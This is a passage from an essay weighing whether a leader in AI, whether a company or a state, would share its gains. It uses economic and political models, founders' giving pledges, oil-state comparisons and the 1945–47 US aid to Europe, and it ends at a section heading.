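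Permitting is already a problem for data centre developers. The Carnegie Endowment report finds that a data centre's returns depend more on how quickly it can get power than on energy costs or tax incentives, so even a delay is expensive. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large new data centres, those needing more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The same policy package would make developers contribute to grid upgrades. By December, a stricter bill was on its way to the governor, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

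Opponents elsewhere blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune (2026), yet the companies' spending kept accelerating. A company that can't build in one place can usually build in another, and Brookings, a think tank, warns that competition between states and localities limits their leverage. A ban on new construction also has little effect on a leader that already has the computing power it needs.

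Employees have unusual power over AI companies because a few hundred researchers could do serious damage by leaving together. But they have also profited greatly from the boom. In *Fourteen to One*, Herbst (2026) relays a calculation that Anthropic's founders and staff, about 5,300 people, held shares worth $433 billion on the day the company went public. That averages more than $80 million each, though the founders raise the average. People with so much of their wealth in the company have little financial reason to demand that it give more away. Employees will also become easier to replace as AI does more of their work.

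Most other workers can't hurt an AI company by striking, because they don't work for it. Their leverage comes from the rest of the economy needing them. *Position*, a 2026 paper on taxing AI use, reports that British productivity rose when power looms displaced hand-weavers, but wages stagnated because workers lacked bargaining power to claim a share. One remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to give every citizen control over a portion of computing power, which they could use, lease out or withhold, much as workers can now withhold labour. Accepting this would mean sharing power, and a leader would have little reason to agree unless people could already threaten it in some other way.

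### Gifts go to the people who could take more

A leader that shares out of fear has no reason to give more than it must. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that can stay in power by paying chooses a tax "just high enough to prevent a revolution", and drops it to zero when the danger passes. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would instead give up a rising share of its profits whether or not anyone was threatening it.

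As AI makes the leader richer, the payment needed to prevent unrest could become a much smaller share of its profit. If a hypothetical $200 billion a year were enough to keep voters content, that would be 20% of a $1 trillion profit but only 2% of a $10 trillion profit. But the payment might have to grow. In the model, the poor gain more from a revolution when the elite has more wealth to seize, so greater inequality makes them harder to buy off. The size of the payment depends heavily on whether people judge a settlement by what they receive or by what the leader keeps.

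A leader that shares out of fear also chooses recipients according to whom it fears. Most of the revenue from Proposition 40 would have made up for federal cuts to health care in California, with the rest going to education and food assistance. Anthropic has pledged to cover the electricity price increases its data centres cause, which helps the neighbours who might otherwise oppose them. When Britain extended the vote in the nineteenth century, the schools and pensions that followed went to people in Britain. Indians were also under British rule, but they had no vote in Westminster and posed no threat of revolution in London.

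Giving the money to foreigners would be poor insurance. In the invented example, a leader that sent its 5% abroad would still face a 40% chance of losing half of what remained. It would keep 76% on average, less than the 80% it would keep by giving nothing. Voters might also resent the gift, particularly if AI had cost them their jobs, and a politician could ask why the money wasn't going to them. A company that wanted to share with the whole world might have to satisfy its own country first.

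Foreign governments do have leverage over the leader if it has built data centres on their territory. They are in the position Vernon described, and can demand better terms once the company has spent its money. This would help countries with enough cheap electricity and political stability to attract the data centres.

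## The case that a leader shares because it wants to and can afford it

A leader that wants other people to do well might keep sharing even when nobody can hurt it, whereas one that shares out of fear would then have no reason to continue. It wouldn't have to be unusually generous, because AI could make it so rich that it could transform millions of lives at a cost it would barely notice. On this view, a winner with ordinary sympathies would be enough, without a pledge or a threat, as long as winning didn't change those sympathies.

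### What a gift costs someone very rich

An extra thousand dollars matters less to a billionaire than to a cleaner. Economists often model this with a logarithm, which makes every doubling of a person's resources equally valuable to them. Suppose AI takes a leader from 10 units of resources to 10,000. Its satisfaction rises by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. It could then give some of its resources away:

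| Share given away | Units the leader keeps | Satisfaction lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2.30 |

If AI makes the leader a thousand times richer, and each tenfold increase in wealth benefits it equally, giving away half its wealth would reduce its benefit from AI by about a tenth. Giving away 90% would reduce that benefit by a third and leave the leader with a hundred times its starting wealth.

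These comparisons are a little misleading, because a leader that has already won may take its gain for granted. Giving away half of its 10,000 units lowers its utility by 0.69, the same as giving away half of its original 10 would have. But a gift of a fixed size now lowers its utility far less. Giving away five units would once have lowered it by 0.69 and now lowers it by 0.0005. If lifting 700 million people out of extreme poverty cost $1,000 per person each year, the total would be 14% of a $5 trillion profit but only 1.4% of a $50 trillion one.

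Even weak concern for others could produce very large gifts, because the more the leader has, the less it gains from keeping another unit. Suppose each unit it gives away adds 0.001 to its satisfaction. When it has 10 units, keeping one more adds about 0.1, so it gives nothing. When it has 10,000, its last unit adds only 0.0001, so with the same level of concern for others it gives away 90% of its resources, stopping when it has 1,000 left.

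The result changes if the leader also gets less pleasure from each additional dollar it gives away. If its pleasure from giving and from its own consumption are both logarithmic, and giving has a hundredth of the weight, the leader gives away only about 1% of its wealth however rich it becomes. If AI made it a thousand times richer, that 1% would still be worth about ten times everything it owned before AI.

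For some aims, progress grows in proportion to resources. A leader that wants to settle as many planets as possible can settle roughly twice as many with twice the resources. However rich it becomes, giving away half its resources would mean settling roughly half as many planets.

### Sharing compared with fighting for more

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that abundance also makes greed less worthwhile. He imagines two actors dividing all resources. If the total is fixed, one can gain only if the other loses, but if the total is about to grow a thousandfold, both can become far richer, and taking 90% of the new total is only slightly better than taking half.

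Suppose each actor's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of its resources, and the two start with equal shares. If the total grows by 50%, an even split adds 0.41 to each actor's satisfaction, while taking 90% adds 0.99 to the winner's. If the total grows a thousandfold, the figures are 6.9 and 7.5. Taking 90% instead of half more than doubles the winner's gain in the first case but increases it by less than a tenth in the second.

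If taking 90% means a fight, and the loser ends up back where it started, then with 50% growth fighting is worthwhile unless the chance of losing is above 59%. With thousandfold growth, the even split is better once that chance reaches about 8%. Drexler adds that a real conflict could destroy far more than the extra share was worth.

But the argument is much weaker once somebody has won. Going from half of the total to 90% adds 0.59 on the logarithmic scale, whether the total has grown by 50% or a thousandfold. That is small only compared with the gain from the expansion, and Drexler acknowledges that his argument needs people to face a single decision about the whole expansion. An uncommitted leader that already holds 90% instead decides each year whether to give some of it up, and it may have no rivals left to fight. Drexler's reasoning therefore gives more reason to strike a deal beforehand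 than to expect generosity afterwards.

Another of his points does still hold after the leader has won. Sharing information doesn't use it up, so a leader that gives away a drug's design still has it. The leader might lose some sales, but if it has more money than it can use, it may not mind.

### Whether a lone winner pays for what everyone wants

Many people would like to end poverty in distant countries, or factory farming, but each would prefer somebody else to pay. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor call such outcomes *moral public goods* in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). They are likely to be underfunded because everyone who wants them benefits whether or not they contributed. Governments address this free-rider problem by taxing people.

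In the paper's main model, a single winner gives nothing, even though one might expect it to pay more readily when nobody else has the money to pay instead.

In that model, people divide $100 trillion between basic goods, personal projects that only their owner values, and a shared good that everyone values. People soon stop wanting more basic goods, but they always want more of the other two. Each person values a dollar spent on their own projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

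| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basic goods | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Everything else | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people agree to contribute together, each person's dollar brings $10 billion to the shared good. Someone would agree to this even if they valued a dollar spent on their own projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. A lone winner doesn't face the free-rider problem, but it also has no one to match its contributions, so it will give only if it values a dollar spent on the shared good at least as much as a dollar spent on its own projects.

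A lone winner shares more than an uncoordinated group would if each extra bit of spending on any desire brings less satisfaction than the last. Suppose people's satisfaction grows with the square root of what they spend, and they put a tenth as much weight on the shared good as on their own wants. By the paper's equations, a single ruler would spend about 1% of its resources on the shared good. A hundred people dividing the same resources would spend about 0.01% if they acted separately and 50% if they acted together. The ruler gives more than the uncoordinated hundred because it has more to spend than any one of them, so its own wants are closer to being satisfied.

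If people's wants can be fully satisfied, a lone ruler may give the most, since only one person has to be satisfied before there is a surplus. People may instead give a fixed fraction of what they have, in which case the total given doesn't depend on how many of them share the wealth. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave today, since they rarely give much more after learning that a charity is unusually effective.

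The case for sharing by a lone winner therefore depends heavily on whether its desires can be fully satisfied. The three researchers are very unsure what people will want after superintelligence, but they think open-ended desires are plausible. A very rich person soon satisfies their limited desires, so even one open-ended desire will absorb most of their remaining wealth. People with open-ended desires are also more willing to take big risks for big rewards, and may end up owning more. The race to lead in AI could also favour them, since founders who were content with a billion dollars could have stopped long ago.

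They do describe one way for a lone ruler to recover the lost bargain. A large enough universe may contain many decision-makers who reason as the ruler does. A ruler who chose the shared good would have evidence that the others were choosing it too, and might count their contributions as in some sense a result of that choice. This idea, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, requires the ruler to accept a disputed theory of rational choice, so it is a weak reason to expect a ruler to share.

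Most possible winners are groups rather than individuals. A company has many shareholders, and each may prefer that the others give. A state can solve this free-rider problem by taxing its citizens, but they may agree more easily on goods for themselves than on goods for everyone. In the paper's example, a nationalist who values national benefits a hundred times as much as universal ones would rather join with one billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

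### What AI founders have said they would do

Anthropic's founders have been the most specific about their own money. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the disruption AI causes, and that he and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He expects that AI could create personal fortunes "well into the trillions", and praises Rockefeller and Carnegie for feeling that they owed something to society. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the pledge at $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's November share offering, though the company's filing describes the pledge as "voluntary, revocable". About half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a programme for donating shares.

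The company's own gift of 5% of its shares could grow with its success. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company has committed only to the first 5%, but the board can choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a company ten times as valuable could have given 15% in total.

OpenAI's leaders describe the world they want in more detail than they describe what the company would give up for it. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman promises to resist the concentration of power and writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in prosperity. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence) and reject a future in which a few institutions keep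 most of the gains. Neither essay commits OpenAI to sharing a portion of its profits.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wants to share access. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), he promises free versions of superintelligence for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. This access could be worth a great deal to users. But free products also attract customers, and an auction favours people with money to bid.

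Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, expects a "universal high income", but in the post quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*, the cheques would come from the federal government, not from him. When Michael and Susan Dell donated money for children's savings accounts, Musk called it "a nice gesture" but said there would be no poverty in the future and so no need to save, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. Someone who thinks robots will soon make everybody rich has little reason to give money away now. But whether robots make everybody rich depends partly on whether their owners share what the robots produce.

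These statements show that sharing is a respectable aim among the people most likely to lead in AI. They are weaker evidence about motives, because the founders were writing for customers, regulators and an increasingly hostile public, and could have published much the same essays whether they were sincerely altruistic or worried about their own fortunes. The staff donations are somewhat better evidence of generosity, since those employees are giving up their own shares and few of them have a public reputation to protect.

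### Rank and control

Only one person can be the richest, however rich the world becomes, but a leader that cares about rank may still be generous to people far below it. If it has 10,000 units and gives one each to a thousand poor people, its lead over each of them shrinks by only about a tenth. Giving the same amount to a rival that already has 5,000 would cut its lead over that rival from 5,000 to 3,000. Drexler similarly argues that vast differences in wealth are compatible with a high standard of living for everyone. A leader concerned with status would therefore rather give to the poor than to its competitors, while a leader afraid of its rivals would do the reverse.

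Drexler finds the desire for power over others harder to deal with. AI might multiply the supply of medicines or houses a thousandfold, but it can't create a thousand controlling stakes in the same company. A leader that gives up control loses something it can't easily replace, so abundance makes it much easier to share benefits but not to share power.

Anthropic's arrangements show how far wealth and power can diverge. Its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder who gave away 98% of their shares could still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust limits the founders' power because it can appoint most of the board, but the founders' own 80% pledge covers only their wealth. Amodei goes further in his essay, writing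 that those at the forefront of the boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

### Gifts that recipients did not choose

A generous leader may also spend its money on things other people don't want. The Forethought paper warns that even a large group could agree to fund something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers. A lone winner could do so without persuading anyone, and might sincerely believe it was helping.

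Zuckerberg objects to this kind of benevolence. He argues that there is "no single objective answer" to what makes the best life, and that hoping for a kind and enlightened absolute power has not worked out well historically. He would give people AI and let them set its goals. That would leave them more freedom than a programme designed for them, although someone who needs a doctor or a house might prefer money.

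Anthropic has not committed to one use for its new fund, which it owns outright. It says it might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly. Its smaller gifts already reflect its own priorities. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has pledged $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it is based. These may be excellent uses of the money, but people elsewhere in the world, such as farmers in Bangladesh, had no say in them.

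Unconditional cash would avoid much of the problem by letting recipients decide what to buy. The leader would still decide who received it.

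## The case that a leader who needs no one keeps the gains

A leader that shares out of fear does so only while somebody can hurt it. The invented leader that faced a 40% chance of losing half its gains came out slightly ahead by giving away 5%. Suppose it pulls so far ahead that the chance falls to 4%, and the same gift would cut the chance to 2.5%. It now keeps an average of 98% of its gains if it gives nothing and about 94% if it gives.

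The leader should give up at most 2% of its gains, even for complete safety, and at most 0.2% if the chance of loss fell to 0.4%.

A small percentage can still be a lot of money. If the leader's gains grew tenfold while the danger fell to a tenth, it would pay as many dollars for safety as before. But if the danger falls faster than the gains grow, the payment shrinks in dollars too, and it reaches zero once nobody can hurt the leader.

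Sceptics think that AI could push a leader towards that point by making revolts and foreign attacks less dangerous and by ending the leader's need for other people's work. The leader might still share out of generosity, but winning could also change its values.

### What winning does to promises and intentions

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. The two problems they identify also apply to keeping all the gains from AI, though that is much milder than trampling.

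Patell and Guest call the first problem the *power shift* problem. A state that becomes dominant faces far fewer constraints, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do, and penalties that once deterred it may become trivial. A government that breaks a promise today damages its reputation, and other countries may refuse to deal with it, but a dominant state might no longer need those deals. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. They think a good reputation would still have some value, because ruling as a tyrant may be less appealing than leading a world that admires you, but they doubt that this would be enough.

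In their simple model, a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage sends its rival a signal of restraint. The rival then decides whether to attack first. If it doesn't, the state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from exploitation. If dominance is worth 100 to that state and it would lose 20 by breaking its promise, it will break the promise.

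A gift made before the state has won doesn't solve this problem. The money is gone whatever the state does next, so the gift doesn't change what the state will want to do with its advantage. Nor does the gift reveal good intentions, because an aggressive state will pay at least as much as a restrained one to seem harmless. The aggressive state gains more from avoiding an attack, since it plans to exploit its advantage later. A leader's generosity while its rivals can still stop it is therefore weak evidence that it will be generous afterwards.

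The *type shift* problem is that the leader's intentions may change. New people may take over the government, and those who stay may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. Suppose a rival would lose 10 by attacking first and 100 by being trampled. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival will hold back only if it sees no more than a 10% chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive. The same doubt applies to AI founders who plan to give away most of their wealth. They may mean it now but change their minds once they have trillions of dollars, or somebody else may control the company by then. The model shows why such changes matter, but it assumes their probability rather than estimating it.

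Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that are uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, it puts the overall danger at 12.5%. Persuading it to lower only the last estimate to 35% would bring the danger below 9%, under the 10% at which an attack becomes worthwhile. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint has to last only until then.

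This is a stronger reason to expect peace than to expect sharing. If a modest gesture is enough to reassure a rival, the leader has a reason to make it but no strategic reason to do much more.

### Why a selfish ruler looks after his subjects

Rulers have often provided for people they didn't care about. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so his victims have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" settles down, taxes part of people's income every year and keeps other thieves away. His subjects produce more because they can keep the rest, and he ends up richer than if he had gone on plundering. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but most of them apparently much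 preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

The stationary bandit also pays for public goods, such as peace and order, that make his subjects more productive. If he takes a third of any increase in their income, he stops spending when another dollar would raise national income by less than three dollars, because he would get back less than he spent. He will therefore reject a project that would add $2.50 to national income for every dollar spent, even though it would make the country richer. He sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most revenue. Olson doesn't expect him to run out of uses for the money, since autocrats can always spend more on armies, prestige and conquest.

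The ruler provides for his subjects only while they are worth taxing. A school might cost $1 billion and raise people's earnings by $4 billion. With a tax rate of one third, the ruler would get back $1.33 billion, so he would build it. If AI did most of the work, the same school might raise earnings by only $300 million. The ruler would get back $100 million, so he wouldn't build it. He would still pay for power stations and guard the data centres, because they would bring in revenue.

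Olson wasn't writing about AI, but his account of democracy suggests a more hopeful possibility. He argues that a majority of voters won't tax everyone else for as much as they can get, because such high taxes would also shrink the economy in which they earn their own living. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI would have no earnings to protect, so they would have more reason to tax a leader at whatever rate raised the most money. Mass unemployment could increase sharing at home, as long as the leader still had to obey the voters.

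### Paying the few people who matter

Whether it would have to obey them depends on whose support it needs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* builds on *selectorate theory*, which explains a government's policies by the number of supporters its leader must keep happy to stay in power. These supporters are the winning coalition. It is about half the voters in a country with a directly elected president, but may be a few officers in a military dictatorship.

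A leader can reward supporters privately, with money or inflated contracts, or provide public goods that benefit everyone. With $1 billion to spend, a dictator who needs 100 people can give them $10 million each. A president who needs 50 million people could give them only $20 each, and would probably win more support by spending the money on hospitals or clean water. The president may be just as selfish as the dictator, but provides for the public because there are too many supporters to bribe.

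AI could reduce the number of people a leader needs. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat other states would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, which would probably be incompatible with democratic checks and balances. An AI company may need few people's support from the start, because a handful of founders can hold most of the votes.

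Selectorate theory is also less reassuring about how rulers respond to the threat of revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich respond with money or votes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add repression, in which the ruler restricts the press, public meetings and other things that help rebels organise. This also damages the economy, because people need to communicate and meet to do business. A ruler who depends on taxing their work therefore loses a lot of revenue by repressing them, but one who lives on oil revenue or foreign aid does not. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders are most likely to survive when they need few supporters and have this kind of income.

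Income from AI would resemble income from oil if earning it no longer required many workers. A leader who had a small coalition and feared unrest would then have less reason to offer money to the public and more reason to stop people from organising.

### What oil states suggest about AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the comparison with oil to states and companies. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people's work brings in money and because people can affect whether the organisation keeps its power. AI that could replace human labour would remove the first reason. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and would have little to gain from schools or unemployment benefits. AI companies could sell mostly to other companies and to states. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse",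 after the "resource curse" that leaves many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals.

They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices, and it has some reason to educate them for other work because the oil may run out. AI might do all of these jobs, and it keeps improving. One warning sign would be a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

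But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote two political scientists, Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. *Position*, the 2026 paper on taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

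Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to a credible threat of revolt. This supports the argument that rulers share to prevent unrest, but it also means the sharing depends on the threat. Drago and Laine object that a ruler who makes concessions can return to repression, and that a state with advanced AI could detect nearly all serious threats in advance.

Norway is the best precedent for sharing at home. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that oil made most countries less democratic but did not harm those that were already fairly democratic. This makes Norway a better guide than Equatorial Guinea to what the United States might do with a windfall from AI. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue.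 Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it can't show what a democracy would do if it didn't need them.

The Norwegian fund also belongs to Norwegians. Drago and Laine doubt that states would extend a universal basic income to people abroad under anything like today's politics. They also expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once those countries no longer need the labour, which would make it harder for people in poor countries to move to the places that pay.

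### Losing influence without a seizure of power

A leader may stop sharing without deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without them. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and rely on most people to obey the law without being forced. This dependence has encouraged governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights.

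AI could erode that dependence through ordinary competition, in steps that might each look sensible to the people taking them. A company that kept human workers would lose customers to one that used cheaper machines, and a country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals. AI companies could then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them grow further.

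Governments have particular reason to avoid antagonising their soldiers and police, who could overthrow them or let somebody else do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would weaken both checks, and that better surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

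People might remain well off for some time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, in which people still benefit from growth through investments or government payments but lose their influence over how the economy develops. In such a world, a leader could share benefits generously without sharing power. Recipients would be in trouble if the leader later cut the payments and they had no way to object. In a worse outcome, AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable.

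*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two versions of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed many people, those people would keep much of their leverage and have more time to use it. *Position* recommends taxing AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

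### When it is too late for a coalition

Other countries might be unable to restrain a dominant leader even if they resented it. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that a world with one superpower is durable and peaceful. In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) observe that coalitions have stopped states from becoming dominant but have never toppled one that was already dominant.

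Their explanation is that states worry most about their neighbours. If China had armed itself heavily enough to balance the United States, it would have frightened nearby countries long before it caught up, and they would have tried to contain it. A coalition would also have had to organise in full view of the United States, and several of its most likely members were American allies that benefited from the existing arrangement. In 2002, the United States was about to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, yet most major powers had been reducing their military spending as a share of GDP since 1995. Russia and China had announced a "strategic partnership", but neither had committed to any significant sacrifice for it.

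Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that American foreign policy operated "in the realm of choice, not necessity". They also thought American power would cause some unease whatever Washington did. If both points hold for AI, a clearly dominant leader doesn't have to share its gains, and sharing them would earn it only limited goodwill.

The historical evidence for this is thin. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves write that no earlier state had been as dominant as the United States was in 2002, so coalitions had had hardly any chances to topple one. Some of their reasons also depend on geography, which matters less in a cyberattack. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne objects that scholars who see no balancing have looked only for new great powers and military build-ups, and have missed subtler forms, such as leash-slipping, that could also end American dominance.

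America's lead in 2002 was not permanent, either. At the time, China's intelligence agency expected China to have between about a third and a half of America's overall power by 2020. By 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought China might be able to compete in building superintelligence.

### What the leader would still need

The sceptical case is strongest for a leader that nobody can hurt, but such a leader may never exist. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and also cause an extremely rapid jump in military power to give its owner a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. A leader whose AI didn't do both could be far ahead in wealth and still have a great deal to lose.

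A leader that expected its advantage to be brief would have the reason to share that Ikenberry describes, to secure good terms before it declines. But it might do the opposite. Olson argues that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon does better by confiscating property than by taxing it for years. A short lead encourages sharing only if the leader expects to need the others' goodwill afterwards.

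Even a very powerful leader may depend on staff, suppliers and allies. Kulveit and colleagues note that totalitarian states still need people to run their security forces. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, factories and computing power to stay valuable, so whoever owns them would keep some bargaining power. A leader in the United States might still need chips from Taiwan.

These people can make the leader pay them, but that doesn't mean it will pay anyone else. Selectorate theory predicts that it will reward the few whose help it needs. A few thousand engineers, chipmakers and landowners could become extremely rich while everyone else received nothing. The wider public benefits only if some of these few use their position to help it, as soldiers do when they refuse to attack protesters.

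AI systems might refuse such orders too. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. If training worked perfectly, the system would refuse to help violate that sovereignty no matter who asked. Such refusals could replace part of the check that human soldiers and officials now provide.

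Developers don't yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Patell and Guest add that anyone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the usual training. A system that refused to attack might still help build a successor that wouldn't refuse. Other countries would also need to verify that the leader had no unrestricted system in a secret data centre, which would be extremely hard.

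An AI system's refusal to help the leader attack other countries would also do little directly to make the leader share its gains. The refusal would help those countries mainly by leaving them able to resist, so the leader would still have a reason to bargain with them.

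## Whether victors share without a threat, judged by the settlements after 1945

If leaders share mainly because somebody can hurt them, a victor with nobody to fear should keep its gains. The United States was close to that position in August 1945. It had the world's largest economy, its factories had escaped the bombing, and it alone had the atomic bomb. Its enemies had surrendered, and it did not yet treat the Soviet Union as an enemy, though by 1948 it did. Its wealth changed much less than its fear over those three years, so the period is a rough test of what moves a victor to share.

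### The end of Lend-Lease

During the war the United States supplied its allies with food, fuel and weapons, mostly free of charge, under a programme called Lend-Lease. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan agreed to surrender, President Harry Truman ordered officials to end the programme and cancel outstanding contracts unless an ally would take them over or the United States had its own reasons to finish them.

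Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told Parliament three days later that Britain would now have to pay even for food that had already arrived. He had expected Lend-Lease to end soon after the war, but not without discussion. According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1945), Britain was spending about £2 billion a year overseas, excluding munitions. Exports brought in £350 million and other sources, most of them temporary, another £450 million. Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, said he could not believe this was America's last word. He reminded the House that he had called Lend-Lease "the most unsordid act in the history of the world", a phrase now often applied to the Marshall Plan.

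Truman denied that he meant to hurt Britain by ending Lend-Lease. In the Truman Library's *The President's News Conference* (1945), he explains that Congress had defined the program as a weapon of war, and that as vice president he had promised to end it when the war ended. The cut-off is therefore not simple evidence of selfishness, since Truman was keeping a promise. But he had made that promise to American legislators, who had agreed to pay for allies only while they were fighting.

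He had heard good reasons to continue. Time reported that month that his advisers had discussed how Britain, normally America's best customer, could not buy much until somebody helped it put its economy in order. In September he asked Congress for temporary help to fill the gap.

### A cheap loan with conditions

Britain sent the economist John Maynard Keynes to Washington to negotiate a more lasting arrangement, and he returned with a loan. According to the agreement as printed in a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Britain received a credit of $3.75 billion at 2% interest, repayable in 50 annual instalments starting at the end of 1951. Equal payments on those terms come to about $119 million a year, or nearly $6 billion in all. Britain made the last payment in 2006.

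Keynes defended the deal in the House of Lords that December. He said that Americans had never accepted "any literal principle of equal sacrifice" among the allies, then asked whether the British had. The British government history *What's the Context?* (2020) opens with this passage.

The loan was partly a gift, since it charged 2% interest and ran for half a century, but the United States wanted something in return. A 1946 government paper, available from the St. Louis Fed, describes the loan as giving Britain the means to join an American programme of open world trade. It also records that Britain would pay $650 million, on similar terms, to settle its Lend-Lease account. Britain had to let foreigners exchange pounds for dollars, which caused a financial crisis when it tried this in 1947. The deal is close to the bargain Ikenberry expects a victor to offer, except that the United States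 offered a loan rather than limits on its own power.

The loan and the end of Lend-Lease make America look stingier than it was. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, the United States provided Europe with about $11 billion between July 1945 and December 1947, not much less than it later spent under the plan. What changed most was the proportion that Europe had to pay back:

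| | July 1945 to December 1947 | Marshall Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About $11 billion | About $13 billion |
| Length | 2½ years | 3½ years |
| Portion given outright | About a third | More than 90% |
| Gifts per year | About $1.5 billion | About $3.3 billion |

Total aid per year fell a little, while gifts more than doubled. The first column partly reflects a perceived threat, because Truman had promised as early as March 1947 to support nations threatened by communism, but most of that money predates the promise. A victor with little to fear gave away a good deal of relief, lent a good deal more, and expected repayment.

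### Marshall's speech

The loans and relief did not revive Europe's economy. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), European countries were running out of dollars to pay for American food and coal by 1947, and George Marshall, Truman's secretary of state, returned from talks in Moscow that April convinced that the Soviets wanted Europe to break down.

On 5 June 1947 Marshall spoke at Harvard while there to collect an honorary degree. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Speech* recounts that he had not wanted to give the day's major address and that nobody alerted the press. *The Marshall Plan speech* (Marshall, 1947) describes a breakdown in trade between town and country. Factories short of fuel and materials made too little for farmers to buy, so farmers stopped selling food for money they couldn't use. They turned fields over to grazing and fed grain to their animals. Cities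 went hungry, and governments spent the scarce foreign currency they needed for rebuilding on imported food.

George Marshall offered American help to any government willing to assist in Europe's recovery, but he named no sum. European countries would have to agree on a programme first. He described the policy as directed "not against any country or doctrine but against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos".

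Sixteen countries met in Paris in July. They first estimated that they would run $29 billion short of dollars over four years, but eventually asked the United States for $19 billion. Truman proposed about $17 billion. Congress approved the money a year at a time, and the total came to $13.3 billion.

### Who got the money and on what terms

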